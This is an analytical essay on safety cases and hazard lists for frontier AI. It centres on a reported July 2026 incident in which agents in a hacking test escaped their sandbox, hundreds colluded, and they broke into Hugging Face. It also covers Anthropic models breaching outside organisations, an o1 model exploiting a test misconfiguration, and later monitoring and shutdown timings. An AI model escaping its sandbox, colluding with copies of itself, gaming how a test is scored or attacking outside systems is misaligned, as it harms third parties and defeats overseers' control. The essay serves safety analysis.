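A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the idea in 1965, and offshore operators have long had to write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, explains how the argument develops from hazard identification. Engineers base it on their risk assessment results and a hazard log, which tracks the work remaining on each hazard.

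The York researchers sketch a case that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two claims support this conclusion. The first is that the developer has controlled the danger of the model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is that the developer has controlled deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Each claim rests on measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards, with test results or other data as evidence.

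The main claim covers every possible catastrophe, but the supporting argument covers only two, which the researchers chose as examples from many. This is fine in their sketch but could be a serious fault in a real safety case, because the argument would leave out the risk from every unlisted hazard even if all its evidence were correct.

A hazard list can also leave out warnings because its threshold for harm is too high. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* gives the example of a model whose goal differs slightly from what its developers wanted. If the developers count this as a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, they might leave small versions of the problem off their list, although these are the cases they could most safely learn from.

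The York researchers' main complaint is that published safety cases for AI concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, and often amount to saying that the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only part of the evidence. The objection is stronger for an AI agent that can break into computers, because testing it is itself dangerous, so a safety case written just before release would come too late.

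### The break-ins of 2026

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability left their sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

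METR, which investigated separately, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test would be scored.

OpenAI's test design assumed that the sandbox would hold, that the agents would work separately and that staff would notice in time if either assumption failed. All three assumptions proved wrong. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* says the incident made the company realise that its safety assumptions were not strong enough.

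After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that the models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of which took place in April. Presumably the people who set up those tests believed the models could reach only practice targets.

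The earliest of Anthropic's cases came about three months before the break-in at Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed and published it at once, OpenAI would have had a directly relevant accident to consider when identifying hazards before its July test.

### Was the hazard already on the lists?

OpenAI had listed this danger in its Preparedness Framework 15 months earlier, warning that a model able to act on its own for long periods might bypass safeguards such as sandboxing and monitoring. The table compares the framework's categories with what happened.

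| Part of a hazard worksheet | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A model can bypass its sandbox or its monitoring | Agents left the sandbox |
| Causal path | A model carries out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Hundreds of agents worked together while trying to understand a test |
| Effect | OpenAI loses the ability to track and reduce its other risks | A break-in at another company |
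| Likelihood | No rating in the tables of categories | It happened within 15 months |
| Controls | Strict security, plus safeguards against misaligned models before large-scale internal use | The sandbox failed, and the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it |

So the hazard was present, and OpenAI had published part of its causal path. Another part was in a separate row, where the company listed models colluding with the systems overseeing them but did not mention hundreds of copies colluding with each other. As in a preliminary hazard analysis, the format did not require anyone to combine the separate rows for a particular test.

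Two of the closest entries, acting alone for long periods and undermining safeguards, were Research Categories, meaning OpenAI had decided that they did not yet meet its criteria for closer tracking. One criterion was that tests could measure the danger. The company still required a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model reached a high level in a tracked category such as cybersecurity.

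The points at which OpenAI required safeguards may also have mattered. At the "High" level for cybersecurity, it required safeguards against misuse before releasing a model, and safeguards against misalignment before using it widely inside the company. Security controls also applied during development. The July agents were being tested, which was neither public use nor ordinary internal use. Each entry in the American military worksheet includes the phase of use, and an analyst who wrote "testing" there would have had to ask what the agents could reach during the test.

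An independent list also included a hazard that describes part of what happened at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* listed an AI agent that "creates unauthorized communication channels" among the hazards of a hypothetical AI company. But the example counted only the AI company's own losses, so a break-in at another company would have appeared only indirectly, as a fine or bad publicity.

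OpenAI's 2024 system card for the o1 model describes an earlier near miss. When the target in a hacking exercise failed to start, the model found a configuration error in the test equipment and used it to get the answer another way. It did no harm and did not leave OpenAI's systems. Nearly two years later, agents did something similar with far worse results.

### Hindsight and missing records

Warnings are easy to find in hindsight. "Undermining Safeguards" is so broad that it would match almost any incident in which a model escapes its limits, and a long enough list of such entries will seem to have predicted everything. A fairer test is whether an entry would have led somebody to act differently before July. "Check every connection out of the test environment before a hacking test, and stop the test if one appears" would have passed, but "Models might bypass sandboxing" probably would not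 have, because the obvious response is to use a sandbox, which OpenAI did.

The comparison also covers only published documents. OpenAI's internal studies could tell any of at least four stories:

- Nobody had considered that agents might attack an outside company during a test. Better identification would have helped, perhaps through a HAZID with a diagram of the network.
- A team had considered it and rated it too unlikely to matter. The list was adequate, and the fault lay in the rating.
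- A team had asked for a better control, and nobody had installed it or checked that it worked. No method of finding hazards would have solved that.
- Managers knew about the risk and accepted it in order to keep to a schedule.

The incident proves that brainstorming is too superficial only if the first explanation is correct, and the public record fits the second and third at least as well. The record is, however, evidence against the idea that naming a hazard is enough.

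California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general says that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested this claim yet, but if true, it would make the first story harder to believe. Any of those incidents that OpenAI knew about before July would have been near misses, which are some of the best material a hazard team can have.

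### What OpenAI has changed

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was revising its Preparedness Framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company had paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and had introduced stricter sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company was still using the old framework on 1 September, when it placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

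OpenAI has also worked on detecting trouble earlier. It replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. In the real incident, more than 30 hours then passed before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, so the alert would have given staff more than a day to stop them. But OpenAI built the system after the incident, knowing what it needed to catch. The replay does not show how the system would handle a different kind of attack or how many false alarms staff would have to sort through.

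A later incident is better evidence because it was unplanned. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through another configuration error. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Detection had improved, but the model still got out, two months after a far worse escape had alerted everyone at the company to the danger. A hazard worksheet should therefore treat the sandbox as a control that sometimes fails, and include a separate entry for the time needed to detect and stop an escape.

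OpenAI has since made it faster to stop a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes a central system called Control Room that can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system breaks down, it refuses all requests. If an alert came after 18 minutes and the decision was quick, the whole response might take half an hour. That would have been more than fast enough in July, but too slow for an attack that takes ten minutes. Stopping a model's output also does not remove a program it has already installed on somebody else's computer.

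The change most relevant to hazard identification concerns safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. By November, according to Raj, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case.

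This answers the York researchers' complaint about timing, since the argument now has to exist before the work starts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, also from November, likewise treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own safeguards. The safety cases could still be poor. Research jobs at OpenAI change often and many teams run them, so staff could easily start copying an approved case from one job to the next. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* uses the term "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm a decision. A new tool or network connection can create a hazard that the copied case does not cover, so each job would need at least a short hazard search of its own. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register include the assumptions behind each study, which would help here. If the register for the July test had included the assumption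 that the agents could not communicate with each other, somebody could have checked it before the test began.

Outside assessors may eventually be able to describe what the internal studies contained. ITPro reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the researchers who did the work. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended, much like a second team checking the first team's hazard list.
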